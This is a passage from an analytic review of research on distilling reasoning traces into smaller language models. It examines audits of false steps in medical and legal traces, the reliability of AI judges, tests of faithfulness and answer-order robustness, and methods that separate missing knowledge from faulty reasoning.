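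The experts agreed with each other only moderately (κ = 0.556), about what one would expect for this kind of task. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* and found that on complex reasoning, doctors agreed with AI judges about as well as they agreed with each other, though agreement was fairly low in both cases. They worry more that a judge and the model it grades may have learned the same falsehoods from similar training data, so that the judge misses the errors they share. This could make all the error rates in Jiang and colleagues' audit too low, but it's harder to see how it could produce a gap between two versions of the same student.

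### Hints, teachers and larger students

The hints are another possible cause, since a teacher that has seen the answer may justify it instead of working it out. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write correct traces for 935 maths problems, once without the answer and once with the answer and a request to reach it. The model scored 95.1% on MATH500 after training on the first set and 78.9% after training on the second. Showing the answer without the request lowered the score by only about a point, so nearly all the harm came from the request.

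Lee and colleagues found no such loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. They measured only accuracy, which also looked good in the medical audit, so their result doesn't rule out hints as a cause of the problem there. But only about 870 of the 20,356 medical traces, roughly 4%, involved a hint, which is very few to explain so large an increase.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a copy of the student on traces from Qwen3-14B, a weaker model that probably needed hints more often. The student's accuracy by vote and step error rate both rose less than they did with DeepSeek's traces, to 78.8% and 41.1%. This student made fewer step errors than the one trained on DeepSeek's traces, even though its teacher made more. On a sample of 500 test questions, 31.5% of Qwen3-14B's own steps were false, compared with 17.3% of DeepSeek's on the full test.

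The student, Qwen3-8B, and the weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, come from the same family, so perhaps the weaker teacher's reasoning mostly contained information the student had already learned, while DeepSeek's contained information it hadn't. That would fit the finding by Li, Kong and colleagues, in the previous section, that students learned less from teachers built on a different base model. But a single comparison between two teachers that differ in size, family and skill can't establish this explanation.

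The next table covers other students trained on DeepSeek's traces, each tested on 500 questions with one trace per question.

| Student | Accuracy before and after (%) | Step error rate before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6 → 74.4 | 29.7 → 49.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 → 80.8 | 31.5 → 37.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8 → 84.2 | 22.8 → 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8 → 73.6 | 31.2 → 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6 → 67.6 | 56.5 → 49.1 |

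The decline is smaller in the larger Qwen students, about 4 to 5 points when averaged by question. Steps got worse in four students, but each student was trained only once, so that finding is firmer than any comparison of how much worse the steps got at each size.

### Where the pattern stops

Mistral-7B is the exception in the table, with better answers and fewer false steps. Jiang and colleagues explain that it started with so little knowledge that training on the traces added to it, whereas a more capable model already has the basics and learns to sound like an expert without always having the knowledge to support what it says.

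The improvement in Mistral's steps is less certain than it looks in the table. The judge was unsure about 14.9% of Mistral's steps after distillation and almost none before. If all of those steps were false, Mistral's error rate would be about 57%, the same as before distillation. The result does show that DeepSeek's traces don't greatly increase the error rate of every student.

Jiang and colleagues also ran the procedure on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6%. The step error rate fell from 9.2% to 8.6%, but rose by 1.1 points when averaged by question. Either change in the error rate is tiny compared with the medical results. The student had little room to improve, and its explanations were short and closely tied to the answer. This experiment also differed from the medical one in using no hinted traces.

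The mathematics result is harder to interpret. On GSM8K, accuracy barely moved (92.4% to 92.6%), while the step error rate rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. Jiang and colleagues don't count this as a repeat of the medical result, because the teacher's step error rate, at 8.8%, was already higher than the base student's, and the student might have copied its teacher's faults. But the student ended up with a higher error rate than the teacher too, and the error rates in maths and medicine both grew by roughly two thirds. The judge's verdicts were much less certain for the distilled student's maths steps than for the base student's, so the exact size of the increase is doubtful, but counting every uncertain step as correct still leaves a rise of 3.1 points. The problem may not be as specific to medicine as the audit's conclusion suggests.

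### Why a right answer leaves the steps unchecked

Jiang and colleagues attribute this to how little a short answer constrains a long rationale. A student model can correctly choose option D even if some of its dozen claims about symptoms, mechanisms and rejected diagnoses are false. In a calculation, by contrast, a false step usually makes the result wrong.

A simple model makes the difference visible. Suppose that a step is false with probability e, that a false step spoils the answer with probability s, and that the steps are independent of one another. Among traces with a right answer, the share of false steps is then

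e(1 − s) / (1 − es)

Checking the answer cuts the share of false steps from 30% to about 4% if e = 0.3 and s = 0.9, as in a tightly linked calculation. If s = 0.1, as when most errors concern options the student rejects anyway, the share falls only to about 28%. Real steps aren't independent, but the formula explains why the same filter can work well in arithmetic and do almost nothing in a diagnosis.

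Two studies from November 2026 found the same problem elsewhere. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in the records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. Judges that saw only the final answer could not detect errors that left that answer unchanged, and also flagged 56% of the correct records. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check.

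Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied RL that rewards only the final answer. They collected false claims from traces with right answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false claim as one option. Over the rest of the training, the rate at which the models chose those claims rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false claims from questions outside the training set. It made no difference whether the model had retracted the claim later in the trace. So training that checks only the final answer can teach a model false claims as well as miss them, though this study used RL on a model's own traces, not distillation from a teacher.

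In the medical audit, the teacher's traces were mostly true, so it is unclear why the student's became less so. An effect that Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* may explain it. They found that fine-tuning on new facts damages a model's memory of facts it already had, and they trace much of the damage to interference between similar facts. Such interference might produce mistakes like confusing a kidney that can't dilute urine with one that can't concentrate it. Jiang and colleagues did not test this explanation. A direct test would first check which facts in the teacher's traces the student already knew, then train one student on familiar facts and another on unfamiliar ones.

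Training on medical traces doesn't always make the steps worse. In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, on questions about medical images. Each trace had separate parts for what the image shows, the relevant medical knowledge, and the conclusion drawn from both. They report fewer false statements after training. The separate parts may have helped, and so may using a teacher from the same model family as the student. But their judge decided what was false by comparing each part with a reference trace written by the same model that wrote the training traces. A student that had only learned to phrase things like its teacher could therefore also score better.

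### Whether the steps matter to the answer

The audit measures whether each step is true when read alone. It doesn't measure whether a step follows from the one before, whether the trace leaves out something important, or how dangerous an error would be for a patient. Different instructions could address some of these gaps. For example, *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that check medical reasoning, uses a prompt that requires steps to be logically sound as well as medically correct. A count of false steps also doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from failed reasoning, a distinction the next section discusses.

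The largest gap is in faithfulness, meaning whether the student's answer depends on its steps. If it doesn't, false steps would do the answer little harm, which would help explain why answers improved while the steps became less reliable. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence in 14 models, including an 8-billion-parameter R1 student. They deleted, reordered or altered steps in each model's trace, then had the model continue to an answer. The R1 student's accuracy changed by half a point.

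They also altered the questions. For example, they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the models whose traces they could read, the trace did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of such cases. For the R1 student, the figure was 50.9%.

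Xu and colleagues conclude that medical traces are largely decorative. The unchanged answers are weak evidence for that on their own, because two clinicians judged that the original answer was still defensible for 98.5% of the altered questions they reviewed. The edits to the traces have the same weakness as planted errors on GSM8K, since the model could still see the question and solve it again. The traces' failure to mention the change to the question is stronger evidence, because a trace that discusses the wrong form of a disease can't be a record of how the model handled the question it was given.

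In Jiang and colleagues' test with truncated traces, the student's eventual answer became less probable partway through and then recovered, so the text it wrote had some influence on its choice. It is unknown whether the false steps in that text had any. Correcting them one at a time and letting the student finish the trace would show how often its answer depends on a false step.

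## Medicine: missing knowledge or failed reasoning

A student model can get a medical question wrong because it lacks a fact or because it reasons badly from facts it has. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, quote an exam question about a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, and his pupils are small. The signs point to poisoning by an organophosphate, a type of pesticide that could well be on a tractor, and the antidote is atropine. A model might not know that organophosphates cause these signs, or it might know this and still not connect the pesticide with the tractor.

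The two failures need different remedies, because better training in reasoning won't supply a missing fact and more medical text won't help a model that misuses what it knows. Occasionally a trace shows which failure occurred. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, describe how MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, answered a question about the same kind of poisoning. It recognised the condition and named atropine as the antidote, but then chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse. Most traces, like the eye-drop explanation, are less clear.

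### Separate scores for facts and progress

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, split each trace into steps and give it two scores. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps that agree with facts retrieved from medical textbooks. Information gain measures how far the steps lead towards the right answer. A separate model reads the question and the trace up to step i, and PPL_i is its perplexity on the true answer, a measure of how unexpected that answer still is. For an answer of one token, perplexity is 1 divided by the token's probability. For a trace of n steps,

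InfoGain = (1/n) × Σ (PPL_{i−1} − PPL_i)

where PPL_0 is the perplexity before any step. Here is an invented trace for the mechanic, with a starting perplexity of 8.

| Step | Agrees with textbook | Perplexity of "atropine" afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Small pupils, sweating and wheezing suggest organophosphate poisoning." | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| "Farmers use organophosphates on crops." | Yes | 4 | 0 |
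| "Organophosphates block acetylcholine receptors, so he needs a drug that acts there." | No | 2 | 2 |

The Knowledge Index is 2/3, and the information gain is (4 + 0 + 2)/3 = 2. The third step is false, because organophosphates disable the enzyme that breaks acetylcholine down. It still raises the probability that the reading model assigns to atropine, which does act on those receptors.

Information gain depends only on the first and last perplexities and the number of steps, because the perplexities in between cancel out, leaving (PPL_0 − PPL_n)/n. If the student repeated the remark about farmers three more times, its information gain would halve to 1 and its Knowledge Index would rise to 83%. Wu and colleagues found that information gain was 38.9% lower on average after SFT than in untrained models, and they conclude that SFT often harms reasoning. But information gain would also fall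 if the fine-tuned models just took more steps to achieve the same drop in perplexity.

### Whether distilled reasoning transfers to medicine

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on medical data, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and tested them on five benchmarks.

| Average after medical SFT | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 38.07 | 52.79 |
| Knowledge Index (%) | 56.49 | 63.40 |
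| Information gain | 2.249 | 2.347 |

The ordinary model also stayed ahead after further training with RL. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general reasoning abilities of R1-distilled models do not transfer effectively to medicine.

Their own scores suggest instead that the distilled model lacked medical knowledge more than the ability to reason. The two models' steps led towards the answer almost equally well, but the distilled model's steps were less often true. Wu and colleagues describe the two models as sharing a backbone, but the distilled one started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose extra mathematics training may have made it lose medical facts before it was trained on R1's traces. The comparison lacks a control, which would be Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself fine-tuned on the same medical data. If that model scored below 38%, R1's traces helped in medicine after all.

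Missing knowledge doesn't explain everything, though. On one of the five benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, the distilled model had the higher Knowledge Index but far lower accuracy. The near-tie in information gain is also fragile, because one benchmark, MedMCQA, dominates the average. The paper also contains at least one slip, because its text gives an average as 54.06 but the five scores in the table average 60.02.

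The claim that RL improves medical knowledge by removing false statements also has little support. RL raised the ordinary model's Knowledge Index from 63.4 to 64.2 but lowered the distilled model's by 2.2 points, to 54.3.

Other comparisons are evidence against a general failure to transfer. *MediQAl* (2025) uses French medical exam questions to compare reasoning models from three families with their base versions. On questions with a single right answer, the reasoning models scored an average of 10.67 points higher than the base versions when the question required reasoning, and 4.02 points higher when it tested understanding. The 70-billion-parameter R1 student was the only model in these pairs that did better on the reasoning questions than on the others. But the averages also include R1 itself, so they don't isolate the effect of distillation.

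The evidence for a small student is mixed. In the medical tests by Xu and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter R1 student averaged 60% when writing out its steps, and Llama-3.1-8B, which is probably from the same family, averaged 51% when doing the same. But Llama did 12 points better when it answered directly, which would put it slightly ahead of the student.

If a student mainly lacks facts, giving it the facts should help. *RARE* (2025), a study of training with retrieved documents, tested this on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Adding passages from a medical database to the prompt raised the student's MedQA score from 56.5% to 72.7%. R1, its teacher, scored about the same without such passages (93.2%) as with them (92.8%). The student could evidently use facts that its teacher already had. However, some passages may have nearly stated the answer, and using those would have taken little reasoning.

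### Sorting the questions

Thapa and colleagues separated knowledge from reasoning by sorting questions instead of steps. They trained a small language model, PubMedBERT, on questions that experts had labelled as testing mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning. On 100 held-out questions, its labels matched the experts' 81% of the time, about as often as another medical expert's did (79%). But a formula that used only the number of words in the question reached 72%, so the classifier may rely largely on length. Questions that need reasoning are usually longer because they describe a patient in detail.

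This classifier labels only 32.8% of the 12,609 questions in 11 benchmarks as reasoning-heavy. That share varies widely by benchmark, from 8.5% for MedMCQA to 65.4% for MedQA and 97.7% for MedBullets. MedMCQA supplies a third of the questions, and without it the overall share would be 45%. If the classifier mislabels 19% of reasoning-heavy questions and 19% of the others, the true overall share would be about 22%, because 0.81 × 0.22 + 0.19 × 0.78 ≈ 0.33.

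These shares may explain one result in the audit by Jiang and colleagues. Distillation raised their student's accuracy on MedQA and MedBullets but not on MedMCQA, as one would expect if traces mainly help with questions that need reasoning. But the student had also trained on MedQA questions, which resemble MedBullets more than MedMCQA.

Thapa and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on several medical datasets, after removing examples known to overlap with the test questions. The m23k set has about 23,000 examples with long traces from R1. MedReason has about 32,000 examples with shorter traces, which GPT-4o wrote using a graph of medical facts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

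| Model | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct answer | 48.4 | 36.0 |
| Llama, prompted to think step by step | 56.9 | 40.7 |
| Llama trained on MedReason, answers only | 55.1 | 44.4 |
| Llama trained on MedReason, with traces | 54.9 | 41.2 |
| Llama trained on m23k, answers only | 52.5 | 38.3 |
| Llama trained on m23k, with traces | 60.5 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

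Every model did worse on the reasoning-heavy questions. This is weak evidence that the students reason poorly, because R1's gap (11 points) is nearly as large as that of the student trained on its traces (13 points). The reasoning-heavy questions may simply be harder. They also require facts, so a wrong answer to one, such as the question about the mechanic, can come from missing knowledge.

Thapa and colleagues conclude that improvements on these benchmarks come mostly from better factual recall. That is true if we count the additional questions answered correctly, since two thirds of all the questions are knowledge-heavy. But compared with training on m23k's answers alone, R1's traces raised scores by 8.0 points on the knowledge-heavy questions and 8.8 on the reasoning-heavy ones. GPT-4o's traces brought no similar gains, and on MedReason they lowered both scores. Llama did better overall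 with the two most similar MedReason examples in its prompt (52.8%) than after fine-tuning on the whole set with traces (50.4%).

The second row of the table shows how hard it is to separate knowledge from reasoning. A request to think step by step adds no medical facts, yet it raised Llama's score by 8.5 points on knowledge-heavy questions and by only 4.7 on the others. Llama must have stored facts that it failed to produce when it answered directly. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* treats a model's quick answer as a measure of its knowledge and the change after slow thinking as a measure of its reasoning. That method would count the 8.5 points as reasoning, although writing the steps may only have helped Llama remember. The effect depends on the set-up, since Xu and colleagues found that writing out steps made Llama's answers worse.

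### A wrong first answer

Doctors often start with a mistaken impression and revise it. To test whether models can do the same, Thapa and colleagues began the model's own response with a sentence that suggested a wrong option, expressed doubt about it and announced a second look. They averaged the results over three wordings of the sentence. The test resembles the planted errors in mathematics, except that the planted text is a conclusion rather than a faulty step. The last column gives the loss as a share of the model's ordinary score.

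| Model | Ordinary score (%) | After a wrong first answer (%) | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.4 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| MedReason-8B, SFT | 50.4 | 24.4 | 51.6 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, SFT only | 51.9 | 32.6 | 37.2 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, with RL | 52.9 | 45.2 | 14.6 |
| Llama trained on m23k, SFT | 56.1 | 45.3 | 19.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 58.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.2 | 58.7 | 13.9 |
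| GPT-4o | 68.2 | 63.7 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 5.1 |
| o4-mini | 74.4 | 74.3 | About 0 |

MedReason-8B's accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing among four options, below that of the untrained Llama. Training on those traces had therefore improved its ordinary answers while making it easier to mislead. The student trained on R1's traces lost much less accuracy than Llama did. R1's traces often change direction, which may have given the student practice in dropping an idea, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, including their questions.

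Larger models were generally less affected by suggestions, but size and RL don't fully explain the pattern. Qwen3-235B lost more than QwQ-32B, and GPT-4o, a general model, lost less than either. Confidence probably matters, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge has little basis for rejecting a suggestion. Part of the loss may therefore reflect missing knowledge instead of a failure to reconsider.

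Thapa and colleagues report that the wrong suggestion lowered scores more on reasoning-heavy questions, but this finding depends on measuring the loss as a share of the original score, which was lower on those questions. In percentage points, MedReason-8B lost more on the knowledge-heavy questions (26.8 against 24.4), and the student trained on m23k lost about the same on both (10.6 and 11.3). Only the untrained Llama and the RL version of HuatuoGPT-o1 lost clearly more points on the reasoning-heavy questions.

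### Practice at recovering

Thapa and colleagues tried to make their student harder to mislead by training it on examples of recovery from a wrong answer. With 25% probability, they added a new opening to each m23k trace that proposed a wrong answer with some hesitation. R1's original trace followed and reached the right answer. They also tried RL on 7,627 difficult questions that their classifier had rated as reasoning-heavy. All the students in the next table started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

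| Training | Ordinary score (%) | After a wrong first answer (%) | Loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on m23k | 56.1 | 45.3 | 19.3 |
| SFT on m23k and the difficult questions | 56.8 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| SFT on m23k, then RL on the difficult questions | 58.8 | 47.2 | 19.8 |
| RL on both sets, without SFT | 54.3 | 37.3 | 31.4 |
| SFT on m23k with recovery examples | 56.6 | 53.8 | 4.9 |
| SFT with recovery examples, then RL (BioMed-R1-8B) | 58.6 | 56.4 | 3.8 |

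The recovery examples removed most of the loss and slightly improved the ordinary score. The effect was the same for a student built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose loss fell from 20.2% to 5.0%.

The test resembles the training, which makes this result less impressive. One of the training openings matches one of the three test sentences almost word for word. More importantly, the suggested answer was wrong in every recovery example. A student could therefore learn to avoid whichever option a hesitant first sentence names, without reconsidering anything, and might then also reject a correct suggestion. Planting the right answer half the time would distinguish a student that checks the suggestion from one that has learned to reject it.

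RL had a smaller effect than the paper's summary implies. After SFT on m23k, RL raised the ordinary score by 2.7 points but hardly changed the relative loss. It looks better on resistance only when compared with more SFT on the difficult questions, which made the student easier to mislead. RL alone did worst of all. The large difference between the two versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 may also have other causes. The RL version's scores match those of the publicly released model, whereas Thapa and colleagues trained the SFT version themselves on filtered data.

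### Supplying the facts first

*MedThink* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains the student for knowledge and reasoning in separate stages. In the first stage, a teacher removes poor training questions and writes an answer and an explanation of the relevant medicine for each of the rest. The student trains on these and then answers the training questions. In the second stage, the teacher identifies the student's errors and writes a chain of reasoning for each, explaining what went wrong and how the facts lead to the right answer. The student then trains on those corrections.

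Su and colleagues tested the method with Qwen-7B as the student on three sets of Chinese medical questions, and with a Qwen2 model of similar size on 955 questions about digestive diseases. They compared it with several other training schemes, including StructureBlend, which mixes the explanations with general-purpose data.

| Student | CMExam (%) | MedTiku (%) | ChatMed (%) | Digestive, 200 test questions | Digestive, all 955 questions |
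|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4 | 23 | 79 | 112 | 514 |
| One round with explanations | 26.06 | 22 | 68 | 118 | 521 |
| StructureBlend | 49 | 14 | 54 | 122 | 530 |
| MedThink | 27.33 | 26 | 89 | 116 | 539 |

According to the abstract, MedThink beats six other strategies on every benchmark, but in the table StructureBlend scored far higher on CMExam. Su and colleagues say that they tested only the first 100 CMExam questions and that StructureBlend does worse across the full evaluation, but they report no further results for CMExam. The improvement of "up to 12.7%" is the relative increase on ChatMed, from 79 to 89.

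The digestive result is weaker still. The 56.4% in the abstract is 539 correct answers out of 955 questions, 755 of which were in the training set. On the 200 new questions, MedThink got four more right than the untrained student, two fewer than the student with one round of training, and six fewer than StructureBlend. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The teacher and student in this experiment were also the same model, so the teacher had no extra medical knowledge to pass on.

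Su and colleagues criticise earlier methods for correcting errors without determining whether they come from missing knowledge or faulty logic, but their own method doesn't distinguish the two either. It counts any answer that differs from the teacher's as an error and handles every error the same way. The teacher for the general questions scored 67% on CMExam, so some of the corrections probably taught the student a wrong answer. To test the idea behind the method, a researcher could first quiz the student on the facts that each failed question requires, then give explanations only where facts were missing and corrections only where they were not.

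### Reordered answer options

Both diagnoses assume that the student model chose its answer based on the medical content of the question. A model that favours option A, or has memorized that the answer to a familiar question was C, can choose without medical knowledge or reasoning. Shuffling the options exposes these shortcuts, and several studies from 2026 tried this on medical models.

When Sadanandan and Behzadan shuffled the options of 4,183 MedMCQA questions, MedGemma-4B's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 27.3%. When they moved every option along by one place, it fell to 20.2%. Across four kinds of reordering, the model changed its answer on an average of 59.1% of the questions. In one example in the paper, it chose B both before and after the reordering, although the right answer had moved from B to A.

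Another experiment in the same paper conflicts with this collapse. For a voting method, the model answered 1,000 of the questions with the options in four different orders. It averaged 45.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so no order can have brought it close to 27%. The main test may contain a scoring fault. If the model followed each option's text to its new place but the program kept the old answer key, a move by one place would make all its right answers count as wrong. About a third of its wrong answers would match the old key by luck, for a score of about 17%. This is not far from 20.2%, which is below chance. Swapping only the wrong options, which leaves the key valid, left accuracy at exactly 47.6%.

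Most of the other results show little dependence on order:

- *SurgiQ* (2026), a benchmark of surgical questions, tested 35 general, reasoning and medical models. Most changed little after shuffling. The medical model MedMO-8B and the general Qwen2.5-32B lost the most.
- *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) shuffled questions that require a chain of three to five medical facts, and every model's accuracy changed by less than one point on average.
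- *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found no detectable effect for three of four frontier models on 100 MedQA questions. The fourth, GPT-5.5, gained four points.

Xu and colleagues report an exception. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning student, lost 38.8 points when they reordered its options.

A stable score rules out a preference for certain answer letters, but a model that remembers the word "atropine" from a familiar question would also pass. Removing the right option is a harder test, because the model has to notice that none of the remaining options fits. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* found that even the best frontier models still answered confidently about one time in ten when the right answer or the context of the question was removed. None of these studies compares a distilled student with its own base version, so the effect of distillation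 on this weakness is still unknown.

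## Law: applying a rule or remembering an outcome

The knowledge a legal question requires is often a written rule, which researchers can put in the prompt, replace or invent. This makes it easier to separate knowledge from reasoning in law than in medicine. When researchers change the rule, a model that applies it will change its answer rather than repeat the usual outcome of such disputes.

### The steps of a legal answer

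American lawyers often divide a legal answer into issue, rule, application and conclusion, a scheme known as IRAC. The lawyer identifies the legal question the facts raise, finds the rule that governs it, matches the rule's conditions to the facts, and states the outcome. *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tests for language models, uses IRAC to sort its tasks. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, regard finding the rule and applying it as the hardest parts of deciding a case.

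Under American law, a statement made outside court is hearsay if a party offers it to prove that what it asserts is true, and courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. For example, a car hits a pedestrian, who tells a passer-by, "The light was red." At the trial, the pedestrian's lawyer wants the passer-by to repeat those words. They are hearsay if the lawyer offers them to prove that the light was red, but not if the lawyer offers them only to prove that the pedestrian was still conscious after the impact. The fact that he spoke shows he was conscious, whatever colour the light was.

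The table shows how a model could answer the second version soundly, and how it could imitate each step.

| Step | Sound answer | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Is a statement made outside the court being used to prove what it asserts? | A witness is repeating someone's words, so this must be about hearsay |
| Rule | The definition of hearsay | The same definition, recited from memory |
| Application | The lawyer is using the words to show consciousness, not the colour of the light | The statement was made outside the court and is now evidence, so it fits the definition |
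| Conclusion | Not hearsay | Hearsay, the usual result when a witness repeats what someone said |

The rule step is identical in both columns, so a correct citation is weak evidence of legal reasoning. The imitator would also reach the right conclusion in the first version of the question, about the colour of the light.

### Students trained on R1's legal traces

Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 traces for multiple-choice questions on Chinese law. DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the traces, and the researchers discarded those whose answer didn't match the key. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite a tenth of the matching traces so that each one cited laws by full name and article number and discussed every option. For a tenth of the questions that R1 got wrong, they gave V3 the right answer and asked it for an explanation. V3 then scored all the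 traces for legal soundness and coherence, and the researchers kept only the higher-scoring ones for training.

They then trained the student with RL on 8,000 questions, using the reward

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

Accuracy and format are each scored 0 or 1, and a language model rates the legal validity of the trace as 0, 1 or 2. A right answer in the right format earns a reward of 1.0 even if its reasoning is rated 0, and better reasoning adds at most 0.2. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.3 if its reasoning gets the top rating.

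The next table shows percentage scores on two broad Chinese legal benchmarks, LawBench and LexEval, and on 800 bar exam questions that Cai and colleagues set aside.

| Model | LawBench | LexEval | Exam questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (base student) | 52.3 | 57.8 | 29.9 | 46.6 |
| Trained on traces only | 52.2 | 58.6 | 33.3 | 48.0 |
| Trained with RL only | 54.2 | 60.6 | 35.6 | 50.4 |
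| Traces, then RL (Unilaw-R1) | 56.6 | 63.5 | 39.5 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.3 | 47.3 | 23.6 | 36.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 51.8 | 54.8 | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 58.3 | 64.3 | 29.4 | 50.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.0 | 65.2 | 42.6 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.8 | 66.9 | 42.2 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 61.8 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 61.4 |

Training on the traces alone added only 1.4 points on average. Most of that came from the exam questions, which closely resemble the training data, and the LawBench score didn't rise. RL without the traces added 3.8 points. The two together added 6.6, more than the 5.2 points their separate gains add up to, so the traces may have prepared the student to learn more from RL.

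DeepSeek's R1 students, which had no special legal training, scored lower on average than the instruction-tuned Qwen models of the same size. The gap was 10.2 points at 7 billion parameters, 7.1 at 14 billion and 2.7 at 32 billion. As in the medical comparisons, this is not good evidence that training on R1's traces hurt the students' performance, because none of them started from the instruction-tuned model it is compared with.

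Unilaw-R1 scored 53.8% on exam questions with a single right option and 23.2% on those with several, where it had to pick exactly the right set. A model that judged each of four options independently, and was right about each one 69% of the time, would also score about 23% on the second kind. When separate agents scored each step of the student's traces and rewrote the weak ones, the overall exam score rose from 39.5% to 50.5% after one round. A majority vote over several answers reached 45.7%, so about half of that improvement didn't require correcting the steps.

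All these scores measure answers. Cai and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not analyse the model's step-by-step legal reasoning.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning*, also trained a legal student, Legal-R1, on R1's traces in Chinese and English. They compared 12 models on 17 tasks and describe Legal-R1's performance as competitive. An earlier version of the paper, by Yu, Gan and colleagues (2025), describes ten Chinese tasks and seven English ones, including predicting the charges and sentences of several defendants in one case, calculating the tax someone owes, and reciting a law from its article number. The metrics compare the model's final output with a reference and don't grade the reasoning steps.

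Hu and colleagues found three recurring kinds of error: outdated legal knowledge, weak interpretation of the law, and invented facts. Yu and colleagues had already found much the same faults in R1 itself, which scored below 80% on most of the Chinese tasks. Keeping only R1's correct answers would still leave some of these faults in a student model's training data, for example when R1 relies on a repealed article that leads to the same result as the current one.

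### Students trained on their own mistakes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LegalDrill*, worked with much smaller students, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. In their account, models of this size write fluent, lawyer-like text but misread the terms of a statute or make logical leaps. In the IRAC scheme, the misreadings are failures to understand the rule and the leaps are mostly failures to apply it. Since students this small often learn little from long traces, Li and colleagues built short ones around the students' errors:

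1. The student answers a training question and explains its answer.
2. An auditing model, which has a list of common legal mistakes in its prompt, identifies what went wrong. It turns the mistake into a general instruction, such as to ignore the time frame when calculating the deadline for a claim.
3. A teacher answers training questions twice, first making the mistake on purpose and then correcting it.
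4. The student estimates how likely each of the two answers is to be correct. The pair is useful for training if the student prefers the flawed one.
5. The student trains on the corrected answers by SFT and then on the pairs by DPO.

The score that decides whether to keep a pair is

difficulty = s(flawed) − s(corrected)

where s is the probability that the student assigns to "correct" rather than "incorrect". If it gives the flawed answer 0.7 and the corrected one 0.4, the difficulty is 0.3, and the pair exposes a real confusion. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.9, the difficulty is −0.7, and the pair has little to teach. About 1,000 to 2,000 training samples were usually enough.

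Either Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct or GPT-4o served as both auditor and teacher. The table shows results with the Qwen teacher on four sets of yes-or-no questions from LegalBench. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of right answers, and the second is the percentage of traces in which a judge, Qwen3-8B, found no error.

| Model | Consumer contracts | Contract clauses | US tax law | Privacy policies |
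|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, before | 69 / 66 | 83 / 75 | 59 / 18 | 30 / 24 |
| 0.6B, after | 84 / 77 | 91 / 85 | 74 / 44 | 81 / 58 |
| 1.7B, before | 79 / 70 | 87 / 81 | 66 / 37 | 47 / 30 |
| 1.7B, after | 96 / 89 | 93 / 83 | 73 / 42 | 85 / 59 |
| Teacher | 98 / 92 | 96 / 93 | 86 / 51 | 83 / 65 |

Unlike the medical student in the audit by Jiang and colleagues, these students improved on both measures. The larger student still reasoned poorly on tax law. It answered 73% of the questions correctly, but the judge accepted only 42% of its traces, so at least 31% of its answers were correct but had a trace that the judge rejected. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose only from 0.38 to 0.39 on these questions, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from choosing the more common answer more often.

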